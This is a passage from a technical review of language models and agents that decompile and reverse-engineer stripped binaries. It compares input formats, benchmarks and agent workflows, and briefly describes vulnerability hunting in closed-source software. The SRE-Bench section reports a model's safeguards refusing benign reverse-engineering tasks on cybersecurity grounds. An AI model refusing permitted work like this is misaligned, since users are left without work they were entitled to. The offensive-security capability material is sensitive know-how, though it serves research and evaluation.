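Two kinds of error make such a gap likely. A compiler works out where a field sits in memory from the sizes of the fields before it. If the model declares an earlier field as four bytes when it should be eight, `length` may no longer be 40 bytes from the start, and the recovered program will read the wrong data. The compiler won't report an error, because the invented structure is internally consistent. Models also often replaced a project's own macro or wrapper function with a standard library call, which may not do everything the original did.

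Still, the additions may not cause the errors, since difficult functions could lead to both. The gap remained when Liu and colleagues compared functions of similar length, but length is only a rough measure of difficulty. The label "invented" is also broad. In a manual check, only 12% of the flagged names referred to something that didn't exist at all, and most of the rest renamed or replaced something real.

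These models' training may encourage this. SK2Decompile's structure model earns a reward when its code compiles and uses the same placeholder names as the reference, but the reward doesn't depend on how the code behaves on new inputs. DeGPT, which edits the pseudocode in place, removed only 16% of the placeholders and added almost nothing. Its results stayed close to Ghidra's.

### Giving the model the assembly as well

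A refinement model given only pseudocode can't detect that `unsigned int` is wrong in `fits`. *ASAP* adds evidence from the assembly. An encoder, trained to give matching assembly and source code similar representations, processes the function's instructions. A second component compresses the encoder's output into 32 vectors (lists of numbers) and places them before the pseudocode, where the language model processes them like tokens.

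The pseudocode looks much more like C, so the model could easily learn to ignore these vectors. To discourage this, the training hides up to 10% of the pseudocode's names, constants and operators, and penalises the model unless the assembly improves its predictions by a set margin.

ASAP builds on LLM4Decompile-9B and takes its pseudocode from Ghidra. On two sets of short programming exercises, HumanEval and MBPP, 71.9% of its functions passed the tests, averaged over four optimisation levels. LLM4Decompile-9B scored 62.0% and SK2Decompile 64.7%. The paper also reports what happened when the researchers changed parts of the system:

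| Version | Passes the tests |
|---|---|
| Full system | 71.9% |
| Trained without hiding pseudocode | 69.1% |
| Assembly supplied as plain text | 67.7% |
| Encoder not trained to match assembly with source | 67.3% |
| Trained without the penalty for ignoring assembly | 67.3% |
| Language model not trained further | 63.8% |
| Full system, assembly vectors set to zero when used | 64.4% |
| Full system, given another function's assembly | 60.7% |

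The last two rows show that the model uses the assembly. The evidence for the special encoder is weaker. Plain assembly text gave more than half of the improvement over LLM4Decompile-9B, although some of that may have come from the extra training. With 8, 16 or 64 vectors instead of 32, the score was between 67.3% and 68.2%, about the same as with plain text. Some of the full system's advantage may therefore come from choosing the setting that happened to score best on these exercises.

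Strong general models did as well or better when given only pseudocode. Claude Opus 4.8 had pass rates of 85.7% on HumanEval and 73.2% on MBPP, compared with 75.2% and 68.7% for ASAP. Both benchmarks are public, so the models may have seen them in training. On BringUpBench, a set of larger C programs, ASAP scored 34.4% and SK2Decompile 27.0%.

### Checking recovered code against the binary

The main objection to model-based decompilation is that mistakes are hard to see in fluent code. One participant in Votipka and colleagues' study trusted Hex-Rays because he knew what mistakes it tended to make. A model can turn a doubtful guess into `bool is_valid_length(size_t length)`, which looks like a programmer wrote it.

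Recovered code, unlike a written explanation, can be tested. An analyst can compile it, run both it and the original function on the same inputs, and compare the results. If the functions behave differently under the same conditions, the recovered code is wrong, however convincing it looks. The repair loops in DecLLM and its successors use such tests to improve the code as well as to judge it.

This is a good reply, but its strength depends on the test inputs. A test using ten random 32-bit numbers would miss the wrong type in `fits` only once in 1,024 tries, but a test using only realistic message lengths, such as 0 to 1,500, would always miss it. Liu and colleagues' fuzzer does better than a fixed set of tests, but its inputs still reached only 82% of the branches in an average GitHub function and 74% in an average flawed one, so their match rates are upper limits.

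Tests can also miss effects that they don't check. Liu and colleagues compared return values, written data and global variables, but not the heap, where programs store data they create while running, or the rest of the stack. *DecompileBench* (2025) puts each recovered function back into its original program and checks whether the same code runs. This is a useful test of whether the function works in context, but code can follow the same path and calculate a different answer. `fits` has no branches, so this check would not distinguish its signed and unsigned versions.

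More seriously, the test may share the decompiler's mistakes. Liu and colleagues generated their inputs from the original source. An analyst with only the binary has to work out a function's arguments before calling it, and will often rely on the decompiler for that. In a manual check of D-Helix, every error the tool had missed came from its reliance on the function signature the decompiler had recovered.

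Stricter checks avoid some of these problems. For a short function without loops, a solver can compare the two versions on every possible input. An analyst can also recompile the code and compare the machine code byte for byte, as the contestants in Burk and colleagues' experiment did. This would catch the wrong type in `fits`, because the compiler would emit `setbe` instead of `setle`. But matching bytes requires the original compiler and settings, and the check rejects a lot of working code. In Kohli and colleagues' evaluation, 58% of Agent4Decompile's functions passed the tests but only 22% produced the same bytes.

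Such checks make most sense when the goal is to rebuild source code. An analyst who only needs to know whether `fits` accepts −1 can read the comparison in the assembly, which takes a few seconds and doesn't depend on the type the decompiler assigned.

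## The same functions given as assembly, intermediate representation and pseudocode

Nova starts from assembly and Agent4Decompile from pseudocode, but they also differ in model, training and number of attempts, so we can't tell from their scores how much the form of the input matters. Measuring that requires giving one model the same functions in several forms and scoring all the answers the same way. Pelayo-Benedet and colleagues did this with five commercial models in June 2025, and Kohli and colleagues did it with three newer open models in 2026.

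### Five models and four forms

Pelayo-Benedet and colleagues chose 306 C functions from ExeBench, which supplies ten tests for each. They sampled by *cyclomatic complexity*, the number of independent routes through a function. Ninety-eight of the functions had no branches, and the rest had two to 11 routes. They compiled the functions using GCC with optimisation off, then used Binary Ninja to extract the assembly and the low-, medium- and high-level intermediate representations.

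Each model had ten attempts at every function in every form, which made 61,200 outputs in all. The prompts were almost identical. They named the form, described it briefly and asked for C code with no explanation. The researchers then compiled each answer and ran the function's tests. This table shows the share of all outputs that compiled and passed every test:

| Model | Assembly | Low-level IR | Medium-level IR | High-level IR |
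|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 13.7% | 6.9% | 6.3% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.7% | 11.2% | 16.8% | 32.8% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 57.0% | 34.2% | 33.3% | 56.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.3% | 50.5% | 55.3% | 63.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 65.5% | 70.0% | 67.4% |

(The paper's text attributes the 74.8% and 67.4% to GPT-4.1, but the bars in its chart add up to 100% only if those figures belong to Claude Sonnet 4.)

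The two weakest models did better with the high-level form, which is close to pseudocode, than with assembly. GPT-4.1-nano succeeded three times as often with the high-level form. Claude Haiku 3.5 did equally well with either, and the two strongest models did best with assembly. The advantage of assembly was only 1.6 percentage points for GPT-4.1, or about five of the 306 functions. The 7.4-point advantage for Claude Sonnet 4, or about 23 functions, is harder to dismiss.

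Low-level IR was worse than assembly for all five models. Medium-level IR was also worse for every model except GPT-4o-mini.

### Code that compiles and code that works

Pelayo-Benedet and colleagues often quote the percentage of *compiled* outputs that passed, whereas the table above gives the percentage of all outputs. For GPT-4o-mini with high-level IR, they give 45.8% and the table has 32.8%. Only 71.6% of those outputs compiled, and 32.8 / 71.6 = 45.8%. The same calculation for assembly gives 13.7 / 89.4 = 15.3%.

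Neither figure is wrong. The share of all outputs shows how often a single attempt succeeds. The share of compiled outputs is more useful to someone who can send compiler errors back to the model, because many of the failures to compile may be easy to fix. Applying the conversion to all five models gives:

| Model | Compiled, from assembly | Passed, of those | Compiled, from high-level IR | Passed, of those |
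|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 81.3% | 16.9% | 77.5% | 56.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.4% | 15.3% | 71.6% | 45.8% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 93.7% | 60.8% | 86.0% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.9% | 68.1% | 96.2% | 66.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.5% | 75.9% | 90.7% | 74.3% |

The researchers describe a general trade-off in which code written from assembly compiles more often, but code written from high-level IR is more often correct. This holds for the three smaller models but not for GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4.1's code compiled slightly more often when written from high-level IR and was correct slightly more often when written from assembly. Claude Sonnet 4 did at least as well from assembly on both measures.

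The second table also shows that Claude Sonnet 4 did better from assembly than from high-level IR mostly because more of its code compiled. Its code failed to compile 9.3% of the time from high-level IR and 1.5% from assembly, but code that compiled was about equally likely to work. So the two strongest models seem to have interpreted both forms about equally well, and letting Claude Sonnet 4 see the compiler errors and revise its code once might have removed most of the gap.

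Only about 3% to 9% of outputs, depending on the model and the form of the code, passed some tests but not others, so a model that misunderstood a function usually failed every test. Passes are less certain than failures because ExeBench's ten tests can miss errors, as Liu and colleagues showed with `decode6`.

### Why low-level IR did badly

Every model did worse with lifted code than with assembly, even though lifting makes the hidden effects of instructions explicit. Kohli and colleagues found the same thing with Ghidra's P-code and three different models. In total, eight models did better with assembly, across two unrelated IRs.

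One likely reason, which Pelayo-Benedet and colleagues suggest, is that models have seen much more assembly than lifted IR in training. Another is that low-level IR is only slightly simpler than assembly, so a model gains little in exchange for the less familiar notation. Their slides show a function that returns the larger of two numbers in all four forms. The low-level version merges the comparison and the jump, so the reader no longer has to think about flags, but it still moves values between `edi`, `esi` and `eax` and jumps to a label. The medium level replaces the registers with named arguments, and only the high level reduces the function to a single expression.

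This also fits Jiang and colleagues' study of compiler IR, in which older models could parse the notation but struggled with control flow and loops. Length may matter too, especially for raw P-code. Neither comparison separates these explanations. The results apply only to models that read IR as text, so they aren't evidence against using a solver or another conventional tool on the same IR.

### Harder functions

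The averages hide a change in the order. The number of branches turned out to be a poor guide to which functions the models would get wrong, so Pelayo-Benedet and colleagues tried a set of measures that Maurice Halstead, who also worked on the early decompiler of the 1960s, published in 1977. They count a function's *operators*, such as `<=`, and its *operands*, such as `n` and `64`:

- Volume = N × log₂(η), where N is the total number of operators and operands and η is the number of different ones.
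- Difficulty = (different operators / 2) × (total operands / different operands).
- Effort = volume × difficulty.

The body of `fits`, `return n <= 64`, has two operators and two operands, all different. Its volume is 4 × 2 = 8, its difficulty is 1 and its effort is 8. The function that returns the larger of two numbers, `return a > b ? a : b`, has three operators and uses each of its two operands twice. Its volume is 16.3, its difficulty is 3 and its effort is about 49. (Some tools also count punctuation and the function's header, which would raise all these numbers.)

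GPT-4.1's success rate fell steadily as effort rose, from about 86% in the lowest band to 11% in the highest. On simple functions, it did better with assembly than with high-level IR. That advantage disappeared as the functions became more complex, because its results fell sharply with assembly but less with high-level IR.

The overall averages therefore depend on which functions the researchers chose. Nearly a third had no branches, and with more complex functions, high-level IR could have ranked first for GPT-4.1 as well. The researchers expect higher-level forms to have a larger advantage in real software, which is more complex than their sample.

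They also suspect that GPT-4.1 did so well on simple assembly partly because ExeBench is public and some of it may have been in the model's training data. But training on a function's source code would help with all four forms, so it would change their ranking only if the model recognised functions more easily from assembly than from the other forms.

### Optimised code

Pelayo-Benedet and colleagues tested only unoptimised code. Kohli and colleagues used 50 ExeBench functions, spread across a range of Halstead difficulties, and compiled each one with optimisation off and at GCC's common `-O2` setting. They stripped the binaries and gave each model the function as hexadecimal bytes, assembly, P-code or Ghidra's pseudocode. The table shows the share that passed the tests after one attempt:

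| Model | Optimisation | Bytes | Assembly | P-code | Pseudocode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | Off | 0% | 10% | 4% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 12B | `-O2` | 0% | 8% | 2% | 30% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Off | 4% | 34% | 6% | 44% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | `-O2` | 4% | 8% | 4% | 42% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Off | 6% | 34% | 8% | 50% |
| Gemma 4 31B | `-O2` | 6% | 16% | 8% | 44% |

Pseudocode scored highest in every row, and optimisation widened its lead for the two larger models. With optimisation, Qwen3.8-27B's score on assembly fell from 34% to 8%, while its score on pseudocode barely changed. A decompiler can undo some common optimisations, such as replacing division with a multiply and a shift, whereas a model reading assembly has to undo them itself.

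The test used 50 functions, so each one accounts for two percentage points. In another part of the study, the researchers repeated the test of Gemma 4 31B and got 30% and 16% from assembly and 52% and 42% from pseudocode. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, but the gap on optimised code is far larger.

On unoptimised code, pseudocode helped Gemma 4 31B get the behaviour right but not write valid C. The model produced code that compiled and had the right signature for 60% of functions from assembly and 58% from pseudocode.

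The models could write at most 8,192 tokens, far fewer than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash typically used to edit programs from bits in Chacón Sartori's experiment. A larger limit might improve the scores, particularly those for bytes.

Kohli and colleagues also tried adding information to the pseudocode, with no clear benefit. Adding a control-flow graph lowered Gemma 4 31B's scores by four points at both optimisation settings. It raised Qwen3.8-27B's score by six points on unoptimised code and lowered it by eight on optimised code.

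These results look less favourable to assembly than those of the 2025 experiment, where Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 did well without a decompiler. The three open models are fairly small, so they may need a decompiler's help, as GPT-4o-mini did. The functions were also probably harder on average. Model size can't be the whole explanation, because in Liu and colleagues' study even the large general model GLM-5.2 did far better from Hex-Rays pseudocode than from assembly.

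None of these comparisons included a model as strong as Claude Opus 5.5, which could edit tiny programs from bits almost as well as with a disassembler listing. Pseudocode may help the best current models much less, but this still needs testing on long, optimised functions, where the 2025 and 2026 results both suggest pseudocode helps most.

### Other processors and languages

Pseudocode also has the advantage of looking much the same whichever processor a program was built for. In Kohli and colleagues' larger evaluation, 22% of functions from the assembly version of LLM4Decompile passed the tests on x86-64, but only 4% passed on 64-bit Arm. For the pseudocode version, the pass rates were 32% and 29%. General-purpose models have been trained on assembly for several processors, so their scores may not drop as sharply.

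A program's source language matters in a different way. Kohli and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.1 translate their 50 C functions into five other languages and checked the translations with the original tests. This table adds the results from assembly to Gemma 4 31B's scores for writing C from each compiled program, after one round of compiler errors:

| Original language | Passed, from pseudocode | Passed, from assembly |
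|---|---|---|
| C | 59% | 36% |
| Fortran | 29% | 24% |
| C++ | 27% | 23% |
| Ada | 13% | 12% |
| Rust | 10% | 8% |
| Go | 7% | 7% |

Pseudocode's large advantage almost disappears outside C. Ghidra decompiles every program to C, which has no natural equivalent for much of what a Go or Rust binary contains, such as memory management and automatic bounds checks. When Gemma had to rebuild the Fortran programs in Fortran, assembly was a better starting point than pseudocode, with 20% passing compared with 11%.

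### Whether the ranking changes with the task

All these experiments required working C, which many analysts don't need. The ranking can change with the measure, even when the task stays the same. Kohli and colleagues also checked whether the recovered code compiled back to exactly the same machine code. On unoptimised functions, Gemma 4 31B achieved this for 22% when given assembly and 14% when given pseudocode, and Qwen3.8-27B for 18% and 4%. At `-O2`, pseudocode was ahead by 18 points for both models. Unoptimised assembly follows the source almost statement by statement, including temporary variables that a decompiler may merge, so it may preserve details that affect the bytes but not the behaviour. The counts are small (for Gemma on unoptimised functions, 11 from assembly and seven from pseudocode).

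*LLM-driven Malware Analysis across Code Representations* (Folkertsma, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, tested how well Qwen3.5 9B could detect malware in 242 samples, half of them malicious, when given each as binary code, assembly and source code. The model recognised about twice as much of the malware from source code as from binary code, and it also did much better with assembly than with binary code. Asking it to give its reasoning before its verdict slightly lowered the share it caught, but the gap between formats remained.

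The samples weaken this evidence. They came from the SBAN dataset, in which 36% of the entries from one large section had missing fields. Folkertsma had a Qwen model check 1,000 of the remaining labels against the source code, and it rejected about 98% of the "malware" labels. After processing more than 10,000 samples, Folkertsma had only 121 pieces of malware to use. Each was included because a Qwen model had checked its source code and classified it as malicious too, which gives source code a built-in advantage. Assembly's advantage over binary code is less open to that objection, and it is consistent with the very low scores for bytes in Kohli and colleagues' experiment.

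For naming functions, the evidence is older and less direct. Shang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Large Language Models*, tested 16 language models on naming and summarising functions, but only from pseudocode. They note that an earlier specialised system that read pseudocode named functions better than several that read assembly, although those systems differed in other ways too. Sometimes the form makes no difference, as in their example of a function that encrypts or decrypts data with the AES cipher. After stripping, both the assembly and the pseudocode show only that it passes its arguments to one of two unnamed functions, so a model would have to look inside those functions to recognise AES.

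Finding flaws is probably the task where the choice of representation matters most, but there is little evidence about which works best. In *VulDec*, Grasso, Liguori and colleagues (2026) argue for decompiling first because methods for finding flaws in source code are much more mature. They trained models to turn assembly into C and then look for vulnerabilities in the C. On a test set where 3% of functions were vulnerable, their detector had a macro F1 score of 0.61. F1 combines the share of warnings that are right with the share of cases found, and the macro version averages it over vulnerable and safe functions. Calling every function safe would score about 0.49, so the detector was useful but far from reliable. The score doesn't show whether the same approach would have done worse on assembly.

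Liu and colleagues' results for GLM-5.2 come closer to a direct comparison because they include functions with known flaws. By their figures, when the model worked from pseudocode, the crash disappeared from roughly one in ten of the functions that compiled, compared with about one in six when it worked from assembly. That is around ten functions in each case, too few to rank the two forms. Also, the test measured whether the model copied a flaw into new code, not whether it noticed the flaw.

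For a whole program, length can matter as much as readability. In *A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models*, Chawla and Prasad (2026) decompiled Windows programs with Ghidra and asked models whether they were malware. One 187-kilobyte file became about 2.5 megabytes of text, compared with about 374 kilobytes if written in hexadecimal. Many decompiled programs were too long for the models, and Chawla and Prasad could use only about 240 of their 428 older malware samples.

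Pseudocode is the safer default for most models, especially on optimised code compiled from C, but an analyst can also include the assembly for a few important lines, which takes little extra space. *ASAP* treats the two as complementary views of the same binary, and its model did better with both than with pseudocode alone.

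## Agents that choose their own tools

Pelayo-Benedet et al. and Kohli et al. decided in advance which form of the code each model would read. An agent can decide for itself, and it can decompile one function, check the assembly for a doubtful line, run the program to test an idea, and then revise its answer. This raises the questions of when each form is worth fetching and whether the agent notices when the form it has is wrong.

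### The loop

A *harness* is ordinary software that passes messages between an agent's language model and its tools. The harness gives the model a task and a list of tools. The model replies with a request, for example to decompile the function at a certain address. The harness runs the tool and adds the output to the conversation, which the model reads before making its next request. This continues until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

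On the network program that contains `fits`, a run might go like this:

1. The agent lists the program's strings and finds "message too long".
2. It asks which code uses that string and gets a function that calls `sub_1130`.
3. It decompiles both functions. The pseudocode for `sub_1130` compares an `unsigned int` with 64, which would make the length check safe.
4. It requests the assembly for that comparison and sees `setle`, which is signed.
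5. It runs the function in a debugger with n set to −1, and the function returns 1.
6. It corrects the type and reports that negative lengths pass the check.

The agent relies mostly on pseudocode here and reads only four lines of assembly. Steps 4 and 5 take little effort, but the agent takes them only if it doubts a line that looks sensible. An agent with the same tools that stopped at step 3 would have given the wrong answer.

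Some harnesses give the model a command line with reverse-engineering programs installed. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) instead let their agents choose from 61 operations in IDA Pro. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), where the task is to find a particular function in a stripped binary, the harness runs Ghidra's analysis on the whole file before the agent starts. The agent can then search the strings, bytes, disassembly or pseudocode, and follow references from any match to the functions that use it. Radey and colleagues found that every agent they examined decompiled its binaries, which suggests that agents have so far mostly used decompilers rather than replaced them.

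### The database as memory

A long analysis produces more text than a model can keep in its context window. IDA Pro and Ghidra keep a database of each binary's functions, names, types and comments, which an agent can use as external memory. If the agent renames `sub_1130` to `length_ok` and sets its argument's type to `int`, the tool will use that name and type whenever it decompiles a function that calls `length_ok`, so the agent doesn't have to remember how it reached that conclusion. Bryant's experts labelled code they had understood for the same reason.

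But mistakes spread too. If the agent wrongly records the argument as unsigned, the pseudocode of every caller will reflect that, and an agent that reads those callers later may take the pseudocode as further evidence that the type is right.

Archibald and Thijssen (2026), in *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics*, tried this approach with Ghidra. Their agent wrote names and types back to the Ghidra database, and they steered it towards disassembly so that decompiler errors wouldn't affect its later decisions. It analyzed the first few functions thoroughly, then began to write placeholders. In binaries with hundreds of functions, it properly analyzed only 10% to 15% of them. It also gave the wrong arguments for functions it had already worked on, even though it could have looked them up. Archibald and Thijssen later got better results from a series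 of short runs, each with a small goal and a fresh conversation.

The strongest agents in Doria and colleagues' experiment didn't write to the database at all. The researchers used two small programs that 48 people had analysed in IDA Pro for an earlier study, and scored each written report on seven points of understanding. Neither the people nor the agents could run the programs. Nine models made five attempts at each program. This table compares the best three with the ten people who had earned the most points per minute:

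| | Program 1, score (of 7) | Program 2, score (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Top ten people | 6.7 | 5.5 |

The three agents took about 11 minutes per program on average, while the people took 75 minutes on the first program and 47 on the second. On the first program, about 86% of the typical person's function views were return visits, compared with 8% for the agents. People followed calls from one function to the next, renamed things and came back, while the agents jumped around, read nearly every function once, and relied on the conversation to keep track of what they had read.

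Reading the whole program works when it is small. These agents used no more than 6% of their context windows. To test the method's limits, Doria and colleagues decompiled 4,000 real binaries. The pseudocode exceeded a million-token context window for 1.9% of Linux system binaries and 39.1% of Windows applications, and disassembly was about twice as long. Pseudocode is therefore more practical for an agent that reads everything. For the largest programs, an agent will have to select what to read and keep notes, whichever form it uses.

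### SRE-Bench

Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026), in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, tested agents on larger programs with a benchmark called SRE-Bench. Reverse-engineering experts spent over 5,000 hours writing its 19 programs, which average about 16,900 lines each. The programs are private, so no model could have seen them in training. The researchers built them with different compiler settings and, in about half of the cases, added protection against analysis. This produced 262 binaries with six tasks each, or 1,572 tasks in total.

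The tasks test whether the agent understands a program by making it use that understanding. One group of programs compresses files but can't decompress them, and the agent has to write a decoder that restores six archives exactly. In the games, the agent has to trigger six hidden behaviours that never occur in normal play. Another group harmlessly imitates malware, and the agent has to write a tool that removes the effects without damaging other files. For the network protocols, the agent has to write a working client. The remaining programs are firmware for an imaginary chip.

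All the agents had the same toolkit, which included Ghidra, the disassembler radare2, the debugger GDB and the analysis framework angr. They had up to 500 steps and six hours per binary, and received no feedback on their score. These are the results for the models as the public can use them:

| Model | Binaries graded (of 262) | Fully solved | Share of graded binaries | Mean tasks solved (of 6) |
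|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 181 | 149 | 82.3% | 5.55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 254 | 80 | 31.5% | 3.69 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 60 | 26.9% | 2.58 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 256 | 32 | 12.5% | 1.91 |
| GPT-5.5 | 262 | 10 | 3.8% | 1.02 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 262 | 2 | 0.8% | 0.85 |
| Grok 4.5 | 218 | 2 | 0.9% | 0.45 |
| GLM-5.2 | 262 | 0 | 0% | 0.21 |

Refusals were the main reason runs went ungraded, except with Grok 4.5, which often ran out of context. GPT-6 Astra's safeguards frequently stopped it on cybersecurity grounds, although none of the tasks requires an attack. If those refusals count as failures, as they would for someone using the public model, GPT-6 Astra solved 149 of 262 binaries (57%).

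The refusals also affect which programs the 82.3% covers. GPT-6 Astra had no graded run on any of the 64 game binaries or the six firmware binaries, which account for 70 of its 81 missing results. In separate tests without safeguards, it fully solved games in about 68% of attempts, compared with at least 88% in each of the other four categories. The public score therefore probably overstates the model's ability, because it leaves out its hardest category.

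OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were also evaluated internally, with the safeguards off and no budget limit. Each model had four attempts at every binary. *Pass@1* is the average share of binaries that a single attempt solves, and *pass@4* is the share that at least one of the four attempts solves.

| Model, at its highest effort setting | Pass@1 | Pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% |
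| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | 68.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 53.9% | 61.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did much better here than in the public test, but the reason isn't clear because the harness, safeguards and budget all changed. The amount of reasoning did matter, since the same model solved only 5.8% of binaries per attempt at medium effort. Some failures also came from misunderstanding the task. When the researchers added one sentence explaining how they graded the malware clean-up, Claude Opus 5.5's pass@1 rose from 76.3% to 82.1%.

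Compiler optimisation and static linking usually make a human analyst's work harder, but they barely affected the four strongest models in the public test. The weaker models lost between 17% and 41% of their score on optimised code. The agents could also decompile, and Kohli and colleagues had already found that optimisation does much less damage when a model works from pseudocode, so these results aren't evidence for reading assembly directly. According to Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026), the benchmark's public results page, nearly every run used both disassembly and decompilation, however well the model scored. The benchmark therefore measures what agents can do with all the forms available, but not how much each form contributed.

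The source language mattered less for these agents than for the model used by Kohli and colleagues, which did far worse on Go than on C. GPT-5.6 Sol completed an average of 4.24 of the six tasks on C programs and 3.39 on Go programs, and GPT-6 Astra did best on Go. These agents were stronger, and they didn't have to express in C everything a Go program does, only understand enough to complete the task.

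### Choosing the right attempt

GPT-6 Astra's pass@4 of 99.2% means that a correct solution was nearly always among its four attempts. The private grader identified the correct attempts afterwards. An analyst working on an unknown binary has no such grader and wouldn't necessarily know which attempt was correct.

Of the 262 binaries, GPT-6 Astra solved 191 on all four attempts, 33 on three, 23 on two and 13 on one. It never solved the other two. That makes

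191 × 4 + 33 × 3 + 23 × 2 + 13 × 1 = 922

correct attempts out of 1,048, which is the 88.0% pass@1. If a user ran the agent four times and picked an answer at random, the chance of a correct one would still be 88.0% on average. The other 11 percentage points are available only to someone who can tell good attempts from bad ones on the 69 binaries where the results were mixed.

Taking a vote is difficult because most submissions are programs or sequences of actions, so two correct ones may look quite different. Also, on 13 binaries, three attempts were wrong and only one was right. A better approach is to test the answers against the binary, which is easy for some tasks. An agent that has written a decoder can compress a file of its own and see whether the decoder restores it. The hidden behaviours in the games produce no message or sound, so an agent can't confirm them just by playing. This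 may partly explain why GPT-6 Astra solved the compression programs in nearly every attempt and the games much less reliably, although the games may simply be harder to understand.

The same applies to `fits`. If the agent concludes in two attempts that the function accepts −1 and in two others that it doesn't, one run in a debugger will settle it. It is much harder to choose between four long reports when the agent declares a whole program safe in every one. Spence and colleagues didn't test any way of choosing between attempts, so it is still unknown how much of the gap an agent could close by itself.

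### Where agents get stuck

SRE-Bench grades the final result, so it shows little about where a failed run went wrong. Benkraouda and colleagues studied this by scoring runs on the eight stages of their Reveree framework. They tested nine models from the Claude and GPT-5 families on 88 challenges from two collections of security-competition puzzles, in which the agent has to recover a secret string hidden in each program. A language model judged whether a run had reached the comprehension stages, without seeing whether the run had succeeded, and agreed with a human expert on 53 of 60 decisions.

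On NYU-CTF, the harder of the two collections, successful and failed runs reached these stages:

| Stage | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | 100% | 99% |
| Disassembling or decompiling | 64% | 82% |
| Understanding the control flow | 54% | 54% |
| Recognising the algorithm | 76% | 46% |
| Naming the algorithm | 44% | 21% |
| Extracting the conditions | 49% | 19% |
| Building a tool to produce the input | 81% | 54% |
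| Submitting a correct answer | 100% | 0% |

Agents disassembled or decompiled the program more often in failed runs than in successful ones, and understood the control flow equally often in both. In successful runs, they were better at working out what the code was computing and exactly which conditions an input had to meet. Getting the code into a readable form was therefore not the main obstacle.

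Successful runs tended to move from reading the code to writing a script that solved the puzzle, while failed runs repeated commands and analysed the same code again. An agent that has understood the algorithm is better able to write such a script, so this pattern may not mean that agents should start writing scripts sooner.

Keeping written notes had mixed effects. Benkraouda and colleagues told four of the models to keep a list of established facts and open hypotheses. On NYU-CTF, this raised the success rate of Claude Opus 4.7 from 48% to 55% and that of GPT-5.3 Codex from 28% to 31%, but it lowered the rates of GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 by five and seven percentage points, respectively.

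The researchers also retried failed runs with a budget of $5 instead of $3, more rounds of planning, or an instruction not to give up. These changes solved only 10% to 15% of the failed challenges, so the researchers concluded that the agents lacked competence more than resources. The changes may have helped even less than that, since a second attempt without them would probably have solved a few of the same challenges. But an extra $2 is a modest test of whether resources matter, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rise from 5.8% to 55.8% on SRE-Bench with extra reasoning shows that a newer model can use more resources to solve more binaries.

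Weaker models can fail much earlier. In Doria and colleagues' experiment, 17 runs earned no points. In 12 of them, the agent made at most two useful tool calls but still submitted a complete report on the program. All of these runs came from models with freely downloadable weights.

### Reconstructing the source, then checking it

In Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a two-stage method for finding vulnerabilities in closed-source software. The model first reconstructs plausible source code from a stripped binary. The researchers then give it both the reconstruction and the original binary and ask it to look for vulnerabilities, checking its findings against the binary where appropriate. They repeat this second stage several times.

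They report that this led to previously unknown flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems, including some in phone firmware and some that could bring down servers remotely. They worked offline and followed the rules of the vendors' programmes for reporting flaws. They gave no technical details because none of the flaws had been fixed and made public when they wrote in April 2026. They also didn't give a success rate or compare the method with others, so we know it can work on commercial software, but not how often it does or whether the reconstruction is necessary.

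The division of labour makes sense given what is known about recovered source. Liu and colleagues found that rewritten code sometimes loses the crash that the original had, so searching only the reconstruction would miss some flaws. The model might also report a flaw that exists only in the reconstruction, but then it has a specific claim to check against the binary. Missed flaws are harder to catch, because when the reconstruction wrongly makes a line look safe, nothing prompts the model to look at the assembly. Repeated runs help if at least one of them checks that line anyway.

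### Working without a decompiler

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a compiled program and its user documentation and asked them to write a new program that behaves the same way. The agents could run the original as often as they liked, but file permissions prevented them from reading it, so they could not disassemble or decompile it. They had no internet access and could use any programming language. Hidden tests, a median of 770 per program, compared the two programs' behaviour.

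The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. In May 2026, none of the nine models tested passed every test for any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 came later, so these scores are weak evidence of what the best agents can do now.

The tasks differ too much to credit decompilers with the gap between these scores and those on SRE-Bench. Rebuilding an entire program is a much larger job than writing a decoder or finding six hidden behaviours, and it also tests how well an agent can design software. ProgramBench is more useful for showing what an agent can learn from a program's behaviour alone. The agent can see what the program prints for any input it thinks of trying, which is often enough to reproduce how the program behaves in ordinary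 use. But it can easily miss the effect of an unusual input, such as a negative message length, that it could have found by reading the code.

No published experiment appears to have taken the decompiler away from an agent and kept everything else the same. Doria and colleagues came closest. Besides running their agents with IDA Pro, they gave the same models the entire program in the prompt, as pseudocode or as disassembly, with no tools. This table shows how the average score out of seven changed compared with the agent runs:

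| Supplied in the prompt | Six open-weight models, program 1 | Six open-weight models, program 2 | Three frontier models, program 1 | Three frontier models, program 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDA pseudocode | +2.73 | +1.37 | +0.80 | −0.20 |
| IDA disassembly | +0.43 | −0.33 | +0.67 | −0.87 |

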